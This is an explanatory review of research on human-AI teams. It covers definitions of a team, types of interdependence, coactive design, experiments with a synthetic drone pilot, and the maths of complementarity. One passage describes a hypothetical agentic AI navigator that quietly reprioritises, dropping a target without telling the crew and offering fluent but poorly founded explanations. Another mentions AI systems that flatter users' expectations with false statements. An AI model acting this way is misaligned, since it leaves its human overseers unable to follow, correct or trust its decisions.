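# Human-AI teams: interdependence, unequal authority and the conditions for giving AI an equal role

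## Human-AI teams and the research behind them

A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and at least one AI system in which each member has its own role, depends on the others and works toward a shared goal. Researchers study these teams in aviation, defence, emergency response, medicine, design and computer games. Older papers often call them human-autonomy teams. Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a system that can respond to situations its designers did not program in advance.

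A ground crew of two people and an AI system might operate an uncrewed aircraft to photograph a list of targets. The AI system is the navigator, which plans the route and gives the pilot the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot flies the aircraft remotely within those limits. The photographer sets the camera, asks the pilot to change height or speed when necessary, and reports whether the picture is good. If the navigator sends an altitude limit late, the pilot arrives at the wrong height and the photographer gets a useless picture, although neither made a mistake.

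Researchers have simulated this crew in the laboratory since the early 2000s, using a task modelled on the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. When they included a machine in the crew, it was usually the pilot. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* describes a "synthetic agent" that flew the simulated aircraft and agreed on height and speed with the photographer by text message. If the AI system is the navigator instead, the three jobs still depend on each other in the same way, and a person flies the aircraft.

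### Team, taskwork and teamwork

Most of this research goes back to a definition of a team that the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues published in 1992. It describes a recognisable group of at least two people who depend on and adapt to one another as they pursue a goal they share and value. Each member has a specific role, and membership lasts for a limited time. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reprints the definition in its glossary.

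The aircraft crew is clearly a team because anyone can tell who belongs to it, all three members change what they do when cloud covers a target, and the crew breaks up when the mission ends. In an example from the National Academies committee, several people report to the same officer but each receive separate orders, so they are not a team. A soldier with a gun, a helmet and a map is not a team either, however much the soldier relies on the equipment.

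Salas and colleagues used the word "people" in their definition of a team, which a strict reader could take to exclude AI systems. The committee restated the definition with "members", pointing out that armed forces have long worked with birds and non-human mammals. This change is reasonable because nothing else in the definition requires a member to be human. Researchers still dispute when an AI system counts as a member and when it is only a tool.

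Taskwork is the work each team member does in their own job. An aircraft navigator's taskwork, for example, is computing a route and knowing the aircraft's range, while the pilot's is flying. Teamwork is the work that connects these jobs, such as knowing who needs which information and when, backing up a member who has fallen behind, and leading. Command, which includes the right to make the final decision, is part of teamwork, and a pilot may hold it in addition to flying.

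A machine can communicate with its teammates and still fail to coordinate with them. The National Academies committee describes an experiment with a simulated aircraft crew in which the synthetic member exchanged messages with its human colleagues in a restricted form of ordinary language, but did not anticipate what information they would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed work on the targets. Over time the people began to coordinate the way the machine did, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Testing the synthetic member on its own would have missed this. The same research found that a synthetic member with good coordination habits could also subtly coach the rest of the crew.

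### How research on crews met research on automation

*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) traces the study of human teams to the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s, which set out to measure how physical working conditions affect output and found that relations within the group also mattered. From the 1950s, researchers followed military teams in the field and also studied submarine crews and Antarctic stations. One result was the idea of a shared mental model, which means that team members understand the equipment, the task and one another in consistent ways. For example, a pilot who shares such a model with a photographer can predict what the photographer is about to ask for.

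Automation research typically began with an operator and a machine. Its best-known finding was that the more reliable the automation, the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 under the name "ironies of automation". Advanced automation leaves the hardest moments to the operator while taking away the practice needed to handle them. Summarizing three decades of such work, the National Academies committee reported that people who monitor complex automation misunderstand what the system is doing, lose track of the situation, let the system's output bias their decisions and lose their manual skills.

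So people supervise AI systems badly, but the committee judged these systems too unreliable to work unsupervised in complex or novel situations. Team researchers already had terms for a different arrangement, in which person and machine each do part of the work and keep each other informed. Engineers had discussed computers as teammates since the 1990s, and more capable software later let them run experiments. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) describe a shift in research from human-automation interaction to human-autonomy teaming. They searched the literature on human teams for factors that might also apply to teams with machines, and the ones they picked out were largely social.

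*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), a review by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues, fixed the meaning of the older term in its title. In their definition, people and autonomous agents depend on one another in their actions and outcomes, they work together toward a common goal, and the people recognise each agent as a member with a distinct role. They found 76 empirical articles that met their criteria, all of which reported simulations. The task was a military or emergency one in 57 of them, and 18 of the 76, nearly a quarter, used the pilot, navigator and photographer crew.

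The research base has widened since. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) collected 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025. Games accounted for 19 per cent of the studies, aviation and defence for 12 per cent, emergency response for 11 per cent and healthcare for 9 per cent. Another 22 per cent belonged to no particular industry. Performance was the most common subject, with 24 studies, compared with 15 on trust and five on ethics. The paper did not grade the quality of the studies, so these figures show which settings and subjects researchers have studied, but not how much they have established.

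### The definition by Berretta and colleagues

By 2023 the literature on human-AI teams was large, but its terms were loosely defined. Berretta and colleagues searched for work published since 2021, kept 364 publications, mapped them by the references they shared and examined 45 of the most closely connected. Most used "partner", "teammate" or "collaboration" without defining the term. The only elaborate definition they found was O'Neill's, but they thought it focused too much on what the machine must be able to do and too little on what happens between the members, so they wrote their own.

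The definition describes human-AI teaming as a "process". AI systems learn and tasks change, so a fixed description of who does what would soon be out of date. The process involves one or more humans and one or more "(partially) autonomous" AI systems, where "partially" allows for systems that need human input for part of their job. The members have "unique and complementary capabilities". For example, the AI navigator can instantly recompute a route around a storm, and the pilot can judge whether the pictures are still worth the risk. Combining such abilities can produce a better joint result but doesn't guarantee one. The members also "work interdependently toward a common goal", a clause taken almost unchanged from research on human teams, where interdependence takes several forms.

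Under the definition, roles also adapt during the work, which requires members to coordinate and communicate in both directions. For example, if the photographer is overloaded, the navigator might take over recording which targets are finished. Berretta and colleagues regard this emphasis on adaptation as the main difference between their definition and earlier ones.

They end with a list of conditions they call necessary. The team members share their intentions, develop shared mental models and trust one another. The members also have shared situational awareness, which means that they perceive the same relevant facts, understand them the same way and expect the same things to follow. For example, all three know that the aircraft is two minutes from the target and short of fuel.

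This list is the weak part of the definition, because a crew whose pilot distrusts the navigator is still a crew, though a bad one. Read strictly, the definition would exclude the simulated crew whose coordination broke down, and it would be hard to say that a human-AI team had ever failed because it lacked trust or a shared understanding of the situation. It seems better to define a team by its roles, interdependence and common goal, and to treat the rest as conditions for working well.

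No clause concerns rank. Berretta and colleagues call the human and the AI side "equal parts" of the team, but they mean that designers should develop the two together. They do not propose that an AI system should have as much authority as a person.

### The National Academies report and the question of equality

The National Academies committee directly addressed the relative rank of humans and AI. The 711th Human Performance Wing of the US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the committee's work to get suggestions for its 2021 research agenda. The armed forces were investing in AI for "multi-domain operations", which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace and produce more data than a human staff can process. In the preface, the chair, Mica Endsley, wrote that AI was being proposed as a "force multiplier" and that its challenges had to be balanced with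 effective human oversight, especially where the consequences are grave. The committee set out 57 research objectives, the most distant 10 to 15 years away.

In the committee's opinion, calling an AI system a "teammate" does not imply that it is human, human-like or on the same level as a human, or that people lose control. Who controls whom depends on the mission or task, not on the idea of a team. A search dog can be an important part of a rescue team without searching as a person would, and nobody expects it to take command. The committee also rejected the assumption that people and AI systems in one team must be equivalent in agency, capabilities, responsibilities or authority. It thought the human should generally have authority over the AI system, for ethical and practical reasons.

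The committee also doubted that combining people and AI brings any benefit by itself. It judged that a human-AI team will do better than either alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. All four conditions concern what the human members can do.

The report carries weight as the agreed position of eleven specialists, but on these points it offers what the committee labels as judgments, not experimental results. The field is also small, and some of the agreement between the main texts is among the same people. Two of the committee's members, Nancy Cooke and Nathan McNeese, had worked on the experiments with the synthetic crew member, and McNeese also co-authored O'Neill's review.

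Two questions remain. The first is whether the members of a human-AI team must be equals. The committee says no, an answer that needs testing against cases in which members differ sharply in ability and power. The second is what conditions would have to hold before an AI system became an equal member in some stated respect, such as having a vote or the right to decide. Suppose the AI navigator gives a minimum altitude that the pilot believes is wrong, and there is no time to check. Under the usual arrangement, the pilot's judgment stands. Letting the navigator's figure stand instead would require good evidence about the navigator's errors, and the people exposed to those errors would also have a say.

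Much of the research on these questions used machines unlike those of late 2026. Some experiments used scripted agents with one narrow role. In others, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, made recommendations for a person to accept or reject, and sometimes a hidden human played the AI. Current systems, built on large language models, can plan and carry out work in many steps, hold a long conversation in ordinary language, review their own output and act without an instruction for each step. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists these abilities as the marks of "agentic" AI. A navigator of this kind could understand a change of plan that the pilot explains in a sentence, so older findings about clumsy machine communication may no longer hold. Lou and colleagues also describe a newer fault in these systems, which can give users false confidence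 by making false statements or going along with what users expect. Findings about people should stay valid for longer, and the committee expected the difficulties of monitoring automation to persist even as the AI improved.

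## Interdependence between team members

The members of the aircraft crew are interdependent, meaning that one member's work, or its outcome, depends on what another member does. Interdependence takes several forms, some of which require much more of an AI system than others.

### Four types

In 1967, the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence by how one unit's output affects another. Team researchers later added intensive interdependence, for work that all members do at once.

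In pooled interdependence, members work separately and the team combines their results. Suppose two AI-controlled drones and a human helicopter crew each search a different square of sea for a missing sailor. Each can search without help from the others, but if the drone over the sailor's square misses him, the search fails, however well the others did.

Sequential interdependence runs in one direction, and each member's output becomes the next member's input. For example, an AI system calculates a dose of a chemotherapy drug, a pharmacist mixes it and a nurse gives it. A wrong dose reaches the patient unless the pharmacist or the nurse notices.

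When interdependence is reciprocal, work goes back and forth between team members. At a wildfire, an AI system might forecast where the flames will spread while a commander decides where crews cut firebreaks. Each new firebreak changes the forecast, and each new forecast may change where the crews should go. If the AI system uses an outdated map of the firebreaks, its forecast could lead the commander to send crews into the fire's path.

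Intensive interdependence means that everyone works together on the same problem, and any member's action can change what all the others should do next. When a patient's heart stops, one person compresses the chest, another keeps the airway open, a third gives drugs and an AI system reads the heart rhythm. If an electric shock could correct the rhythm, everyone has to let go of the patient within seconds.

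Most real teams mix these types of interdependence. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best order of messages for each target in the aircraft task. The navigator first gives the pilot information about the next target, a sequential step. The pilot and photographer then negotiate height and speed, a reciprocal step, and finally the photographer tells both colleagues whether the picture is good. An AI system that reports late does little harm in the sea search, where nobody is waiting for its report, but the same delay could kill the patient whose heart has stopped.

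### Interaction and the division of tasks

People often interact with a machine without depending on it. A pilot might ask a chatbot about local history during a quiet stretch, but the answer won't affect the flight. In the sea search, by contrast, the searchers depend on each other for the result, even though they may never communicate.

The National Academies committee called human-AI teaming "a step beyond" human-AI interaction, partly because interaction usually means one person and one machine, whereas research on teams tends to involve three or more members with their own roles. The number of members seems to be the less important part of this distinction. The committee accepted that two members can technically form a team, and a thousand people can use the same AI system without any of them depending on the others.

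Interdependence also differs from dividing up tasks by ability. Engineers have traditionally listed the tasks in a job, assigned each to a person or a machine, and had the person monitor the machine. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue in *Coactive Design* that this method leaves out coordination. For example, giving route planning to the navigator because it calculates faster does not determine when the pilot needs to know about a limit, or what the pilot should do if the limit looks wrong.

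Some systems reassign tasks during the work, for example when a person is overloaded. Their designers still have to decide what to reassign and when, and each change affects the other jobs. If the navigator takes over the list of finished targets, the photographer can no longer tell from their own notes which targets remain. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a blind person and a guide dog. The dog guides because the person cannot see, but to do so it needs to know where the person wants to go, which it did not need to know before they worked together.

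### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design as a method for finding these needs before anyone builds the system. It is based on capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a member needs to do an activity competently alone. A member who lacks some of this capacity has a dependency. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the "complementary relationships" that the parties rely on to manage such dependencies in joint activity.

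A required ("hard") dependency is one the work cannot be done without, such as an aerial photographer's need for someone to fly the aircraft. An optional ("soft") dependency is an opportunity to do the work better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle optional dependencies.

In this method, the designer first lists the subtasks and the capacities each requires. For every subtask, the designer names a performer and rates that member as able, able but not fully reliable, partly able or unable to do it. The designer then rates help from the other members as impossible, necessary, useful for reliability or useful for speed. Repeating the exercise with a different performer shows other ways the team could do the same work.

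The ratings show where team members depend on each other. A dependency is required when the performer is only partly able to do a task and a colleague can supply what is missing. It is optional when the performer can manage alone but a colleague could make the work faster or more reliable, and the designer decides whether to support it.

For each dependency the designer chooses to support, the last step is to work out what team members must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other. Observing covers a colleague's status and view of the task. Members can predict a colleague whose actions are regular enough to plan around. Directing includes requests, suggestions and warnings as well as orders, and people and machines can direct each other.

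Here is a small version for the aircraft crew, supposing an AI navigator that is fast but occasionally wrong.

| Subtask | Performer | Supporter | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the route and altitude limits | Navigator: able, not fully reliable | Pilot, optional: may catch a wrong limit | Pilot sees each limit and the reason for it | Pilot knows when the next limit will come | Pilot can make the navigator recalculate |
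| Fly at a suitable height and speed | Pilot: partly able | Navigator, required: supplies the limits | Navigator sees the aircraft's position and fuel | Navigator anticipates when the pilot needs the next limit | Navigator can warn the pilot about a limit |
| Photograph the target | Photographer: partly able | Pilot, required: brings the aircraft into position | Photographer sees height and speed | Pilot knows how long the photographer needs | Photographer can ask for another pass |
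| Record finished targets | Photographer: able | Navigator, optional: saves time | Navigator sees the verdict on each picture | Photographer knows who is keeping the record | Photographer can hand over the record or take it back |

The table turns "the navigator should be a good teammate" into requirements that an engineer can build and test. For example, the pilot can optionally check the altitude limits, but only if the navigator shows its reasons and leaves time to question them. If the navigator sends correct limits at the last second, the pilot can't check them, even though the navigator's own taskwork is perfect.

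Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Human operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. The team first tried to automate grasping the hose by replaying a recorded series of movements. This often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. The team then changed the software so that the operator could see each coming movement and pause, correct, repeat or skip it.

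In the five hose runs of the contest, the robot used 50 of these recorded sequences, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight did not achieve their purpose, and the operator recovered from all eight. The team won against 25 others with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39. The result doesn't show how much of the win was due to the design method and how much to the team's engineering skill, and the people using the method had also invented it. The record of the hose runs is better evidence because it shows specific failures that the operator repaired by means the method had called for.

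### Experiments with a synthetic pilot

Researchers at Arizona State University and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute tested what happens when an AI team member meets only some of these needs. The AI was the pilot, and people served as the navigator and photographer. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built the AI on ACT-R, a software model of human thinking, and it communicated by text chat. In 120 trial runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 out of 1,000 for its own job, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots.

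Cooke and colleagues then put the AI system into crews with people. They compared 30 crews, ten in each of three conditions. The pilot was the AI system in one condition, an inexperienced participant in another, and a trained researcher in the third. The researcher followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moment. Each crew flew five 40-minute missions. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares the same three kinds of crew.

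| Average result | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Trained researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The difference in mission score between crews with the AI pilot and novice crews was small enough to be due to chance, but with ten crews in each condition, this does not show that they were equally good. At the targets, where the three members had to exchange information quickly, the crews with the AI pilot were clearly slower. Their mission scores also declined from the first mission to the last.

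Cooke and colleagues attribute the difference to how crew members shared information. A member "pushes" information by offering it before anyone asks, and "pulls" it by asking. The crews with the AI pilot gave the fewest status updates and repeated requests most often. As the missions went on, members asked fewer questions about each other's status in both kinds of all-human crew, but not in the crews with the AI pilot. The people in the all-human crews had presumably learned what their colleagues needed.

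Even in the last mission, though, the crews with the AI pilot asked fewer questions about status than the all-human crews did. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), reports that all-human crews both pushed and pulled more information. The crews with the AI pilot stood out because their members volunteered too little information. The AI pilot could identify what it needed but was poor at identifying what its teammates needed, and they came to behave in the same passive way.

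The experiment has weaknesses that bear on this explanation. The AI pilot stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers estimated those scores statistically. It also flew worse than the novices did, which may account for some of the delay. Participants had to phrase their messages according to a template because the AI pilot, unlike a current language model, could not understand ordinary chat. Observers also rated teamwork in the AI and novice crews as about equally poor.

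The clearest result is that the trained researcher's crews did better on every measure in the table, even though their other two members were as inexperienced as those in the other crews. Their odds of dealing with an unexpected problem were about four times those of the novice crews. Some of this advantage must come from the researcher's skill as a pilot, but the higher teamwork ratings suggest that one member who passes on information at the right time can improve how the whole crew works together.

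Merely believing that the pilot is a machine may also affect a crew. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, the pilot was always a human participant, but the researchers told half of the crews that it was synthetic. Average mission scores were almost identical, at 259 and 256. According to Demir, McNeese and Cooke, the crews told the pilot was synthetic planned less and handled targets less efficiently, but liked the pilot more. This evidence is weak because 90 per cent of the people in those crews later said they had suspected the pilot was human, although Cooke and colleagues thought the wording of the question had prompted some of these answers.

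Spenceley and Mehta (2026), in *When robots reshape teams*, controlled for skill by keeping the machine's performance the same as a person's. In 21 simulated search-and-rescue teams, two participants worked with a navigator who was sometimes a researcher and sometimes a virtual robot that a person secretly controlled. The participants trusted their teams about equally in both cases. But when they worked with the robot, brain recordings showed changes in the mission commander's signals linked to social thinking, and the two participants' signals became more synchronised. Replacing a person with an equally capable machine may therefore still affect the other team members. It is unclear whether they work together better or worse as a result, because synchronised signals can accompany either good cooperation or a shared distraction.

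### Shared mental models and team situation awareness

Team members can offer information before anyone asks for it only if they have some idea of what the others are doing and will do next. They can get this from a shared mental model, which is the members' consistent understanding of their work and of one another. The National Academies committee includes teammates' knowledge, skills, attitudes and preferences in this model. The AI pilot had a good model of the aircraft but a poor one of its teammates.

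Team members need consistent mental models, but the models don't have to be identical. The navigator doesn't need to know the camera's shutter speed, but it should know that the photographer needs a steady height for a few seconds. Johnson and colleagues propose that the dependencies between members determine what they have to share, which gives designers a practical limit on what to include. The models also have to be accurate, because a crew whose members all believe that a broken fuel gauge works may crash even though their models agree.

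A mental model is fairly lasting knowledge, while situation awareness is a grasp of what is happening now. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting what will happen next. Team situation awareness requires members to agree at these levels only well enough to act together. For instance, the pilot sees a storm on the display, the navigator works out that it blocks the route, and the whole crew expects a detour that will use up the spare fuel.

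Cooke and her colleagues put more weight on what a team does than on what its members know. In their theory of interactive team cognition, a crew's thinking consists of its communication and coordination, so a crew that has all the necessary knowledge but does not share it in time will still fail. They therefore measured team situation awareness by whether a crew overcame surprises, such as a new target in mid-mission. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* reports that crews with the AI pilot overcame about as many surprises as novice crews did, and that they were rigid, reorganising little when conditions changed.

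Researchers can apply this measure to a machine without deciding whether the machine is "aware" of anything, but they cannot tell from it why a crew failed. A crew might miss a target because nobody noticed it, or because everybody noticed it and nobody had time to act. To repair the fault, a designer also has to look at what each member knew.

### Agents with open-ended goals

Theories of team situation awareness assume that members' shared understanding of their situation improves as they work together. Members notice when a colleague does something unexpected, talk about it and correct their expectations. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption may no longer hold when one member is an AI agent that can choose its own steps, revise its plans and change its priorities.

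A navigator of this kind might have ten targets to cover and limited fuel. All three members agree on a plan before take-off. Halfway through, the navigator decides that saving fuel matters more than the last target and starts sending waypoints for a shorter route. The pilot knows exactly where the aircraft is but, because each waypoint looks sensible, still expects to cover all ten targets.

Ordinary updating might fail to correct this. The agent may revise its plan faster than people can follow, and by the time they notice, its early steps may have ruled out the alternatives. Its explanations may be fluent but poorly founded, and people tend to anchor on the first plausible answer they receive. The agent's earlier output then shapes the feedback they give it, so each round of discussion can reinforce the mistake. Even a successful correction may not last, because the agent's priorities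 may shift again or a software update may change how it behaves.

Lou and colleagues conclude that a team can agree on the current state of the task even when the people in it have lost control of how the agent makes decisions. They propose paying more attention to "projection congruence", the degree to which human and AI expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. In the aircraft crew, a researcher could stop the mission halfway and ask the pilot and navigator separately which waypoints come next and which target they would give up first. If their answers differ, the crew has a problem that the researcher could not detect from the good pictures it has taken so far.

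The argument comes from a commentary that reports no new experiment, and its strength depends on how open-ended the agent is. If an operator fixed the navigator's priorities for the whole mission, froze its software version and required it to announce every change of plan, the older theory would apply with few changes. Another objection is that human teammates also revise plans without telling anyone. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability restrain people in ways that do not yet restrain AI agents, which is plausible for a professional crew but less so for a group of strangers.

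Lou and colleagues regard shared awareness as necessary but not sufficient to keep a team stable. The synthetic pilot caused problems by being too rigid, whereas the agents they worry about would cause problems by changing too much. In both cases, the other team members cannot get the right information early enough to adjust.

Testing the argument would take longer studies than researchers usually run. The crews with the synthetic pilot worked together for one session of about seven hours, which left little time for priorities to drift. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 empirical studies and found that most concentrated on roles, coordination and shared mental models. They judged that too little research has examined how such teams form and how they improve over the long term.

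### Is interdependence well enough defined?

The National Academies committee made interdependence part of its definition of a team, but in *'Human-AI Teaming' – Review of the National Academies of Science Report*, Ryan Quandt (2023) objects that the committee never defined the word. Quandt argues that an AI system needs more than an assigned role serving a stated goal to be a team member, although the report could suggest otherwise because it describes members by what they do, know and contribute. In his counterexample, a person who sits at a station and follows instructions, unaware of the goal or of anyone else working toward it, contributes but is not part of a team.

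The four types do not fully answer this objection, because they describe how work is connected whether or not the workers form a team. If the person at the station calculates altitude limits that somebody passes to a pilot, the pilot depends on that work, and the interdependence is sequential. Pooled interdependence is even easier to find outside teams. Salespeople in different cities may never deal with one another, yet their sales add up to one company total. Johnson and colleagues noted a similar gap in Thompson's theory, which sorted interdependence into types without defining it.

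*Coactive Design* goes further by limiting interdependence to relationships within "joint activity", where what each party does depends on what the other does over a sustained series of actions. The person at the station does not meet this condition, since nothing the pilot does changes the next calculation. Quandt's complaint about the report is fair, because the committee cited Johnson and colleagues' method and could have adopted their definition too.

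His own requirements are harder to accept. Quandt wants team members to share an intent, coordinate and be relatively autonomous. He also wants an AI member to be aware of its task, aware that its teammates are aware of theirs, aware that they are aware of its awareness, and so on without end. Taken literally, the awareness requirement would rule out the search dog that the committee counted as a team member, and probably most people in an emergency. In a footnote, he explains it more modestly to mean that each member assumes the others are handling their own tasks in a similarly rational way.

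The counterexample also has less force against the full definition by Salas and colleagues, in which team members pursue a goal they share and value. Someone who has never heard of the goal cannot share it. This reply works for people but is hard to apply to an AI system, because it is not obvious what would count as the system valuing a goal.

A more practical condition is that each member adjusts its work to what the others do to serve the common goal, and that the others can adjust to it. Researchers can test this by delaying a message or changing a target and watching who responds. The person at the station would fail this test, while a search dog that changes direction at its handler's signal would pass. The synthetic pilot would pass in part. It negotiated height and speed with the photographer but rarely acted on unstated needs.

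## Differences in ability and role

A team needs more than interdependence, since salespeople in different cities depend on one another for their company's sales total without forming a team. The National Academies committee adds heterogeneity, meaning that members differ in their abilities, knowledge, roles or powers. The committee considers heterogeneity together with interdependence the main feature that separates a team from a group.

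Interdependence and differences in ability or role can occur separately. A dentist, a plumber and a pilot who live on the same street have very different skills, but none of them needs the others to work. The salespeople depend on each other for the total, but they all do the same job. The aircraft crew has both. Each member has a different job and information that the others need and can't easily get themselves, so they have to coordinate.

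The rule has exceptions. Eight rowers in a racing boat make nearly the same movement, yet few people would deny that they are a team. It seems safer to treat heterogeneity as the usual reason teams need coordination than as a strict condition for being a team. The committee also thought that long-lasting teams need some overlap in roles, so that members can back each other up or take over when somebody is absent. A crew would be in trouble, for example, if its navigator failed and nobody else could work out a route home.

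### Taskwork and command

Team members can differ in taskwork, as when one flies and another navigates, and in teamwork, as when the pilot is in command and makes the final decisions.

Differences in ability and role don't have to go together. On an airliner, the captain and the first officer can both fly the aircraft and often take turns, but the captain is in command throughout. In the photography crew, the AI navigator may calculate better routes than the pilot ever could, while the pilot still commands. Anyone who wants to put the navigator in command therefore needs evidence that it can command, for example that it recognises when a target is no longer worth the risk, and a long record of correct altitude limits doesn't provide that evidence.

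The committee expected AI systems to specialise in narrow tasks, such as those that need fast calculation or a large memory, and to take on work that people would rather avoid. People would do what they do best, such as "key decision making" and "adaptive planning". Yet the committee also proposed research on AI systems that assemble teams, swap members in and out and alert them to conflicting goals. It was therefore willing to consider AI for some teamwork, including the choice of members, which is a considerable power. Its division of work rested on a judgment of what people did better in 2022, which later evidence can change.

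### The comparison with working animals

A dog and its handler differ greatly in ability and role. Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, recommends such pairs as a model for teams with machines. In a drug search, the handler gives commands and the dog signals when it smells something. The handler trusts the dog because they have trained together and the handler knows how it will respond. Lum adds that people expect less intelligence from animals than from other people, so an animal's limits frustrate them less.

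The committee also thought that working animals might be a better comparison than human colleagues, partly because animals seem to cooperate with people without much insight into human minds. People use a "theory of mind" to work out what a colleague believes and wants, while animals may have only a "theory of behaviour", an understanding of what a person tends to do in a given situation. A dog can learn to run to the door when its handler picks up the lead without working out what the handler believes. If a dog can be a good team member this way, an AI system may not need humanlike understanding either, although the committee listed the limits of such teammates as an open research question.

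The comparison fails for AI systems built on large language models, because Lum's argument assumes that neither animals nor robots can communicate with people in natural language. A search dog can signal that it has found a scent, but an AI system can also suggest a plan, explain it and answer objections. It might suggest starting on the east side because the wind will turn at noon. A handler can check the dog's signal by searching the place it indicates. A search leader can't check a plan for the whole day as directly and has to judge the AI system's reasons, which may be fluent but wrong.

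The comparison with a dog also fails for AI systems that can plan. No dog can plan a search, so the example gives no guidance on whether an AI system that can plan one should lead it. The comparison supports the committee's view that team members don't have to be equals. It can't show that an AI system should stay subordinate, since the dog is subordinate partly because it lacks abilities that the AI system may have.

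### Complementarity

A team whose members have different abilities may do better than any of them alone. Researchers call this result complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing losses, meaning the errors that the human, the AI system and the team make on the same set of cases. When accuracy is the measure, the condition is:

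accuracy of team > max(accuracy of human alone, accuracy of AI alone)

A team that outperforms the human but not the AI doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each check the same 100 X-rays for broken bones.

| Who is right | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 70 |
| Only the radiologist | 10 |
| Only the AI | 15 |
| Neither | 5 |

The radiologist is right in 80 cases and the AI in 85. Where they agree, the team has no reason to change the answer, so it gets 70 cases right and 5 wrong. They disagree on the other 25. If the team picks the right answer in a share *q* of these, it gets 70 + 25*q* cases right, which beats the AI's 85 only if *q* is greater than 0.6.

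A team that always followed the AI would be right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, a proportion of 0.6, and would score 85. Always following the radiologist would give 80, tossing a coin would give 82.5 on average, and choosing perfectly would give 95. The team therefore gains from including the radiologist only if it can recognise when the radiologist is right well enough to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements.

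More generally, if only the human is right in *h* cases and only the AI in *a* cases, the team beats the AI when *q* > *a*/(*a* + *h*), and it can get at most *h* more cases right than the AI. This potential gain depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on their accuracy. The radiologist and the AI could also score 80 and 85 if both were right in 80 cases, only the AI in 5 and neither in 15. The radiologist could then correct none of the AI's errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and machine errors in its mathematical model, and links this correlation to earlier research in which social influence made people's judgments more alike. This suggests that showing the radiologist the AI's answer too early could remove the differences in judgment that make a second opinion useful.

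The example leaves out some of what happens in real teams. The two members might talk each other out of an answer that both had right. With more than two possible answers, discussion might also lead them to one that neither had proposed, which could take the team above 95. Most formal work covers one human and one AI system, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, so it doesn't directly describe a crew of three.

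### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The main historical evidence on complementarity comes from a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

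| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human and AI together, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Creation tasks showed a gain, but it comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference in results between the two kinds of task is probably real.

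Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment to illustrate why relative ability matters. Participants identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 90 per cent of the time. Participants looking for fake hotel reviews were right only 55 per cent of the time alone. The AI again scored 73 per cent, but the two together scored 69 per cent, so the participants would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

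These experiments are weaker evidence about teams than their averages suggest. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The person and the AI usually both did the whole task, so their roles differed little. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with only four results it could easily be due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, such as a flight where the pilot can't plan the route and the navigator can't fly.

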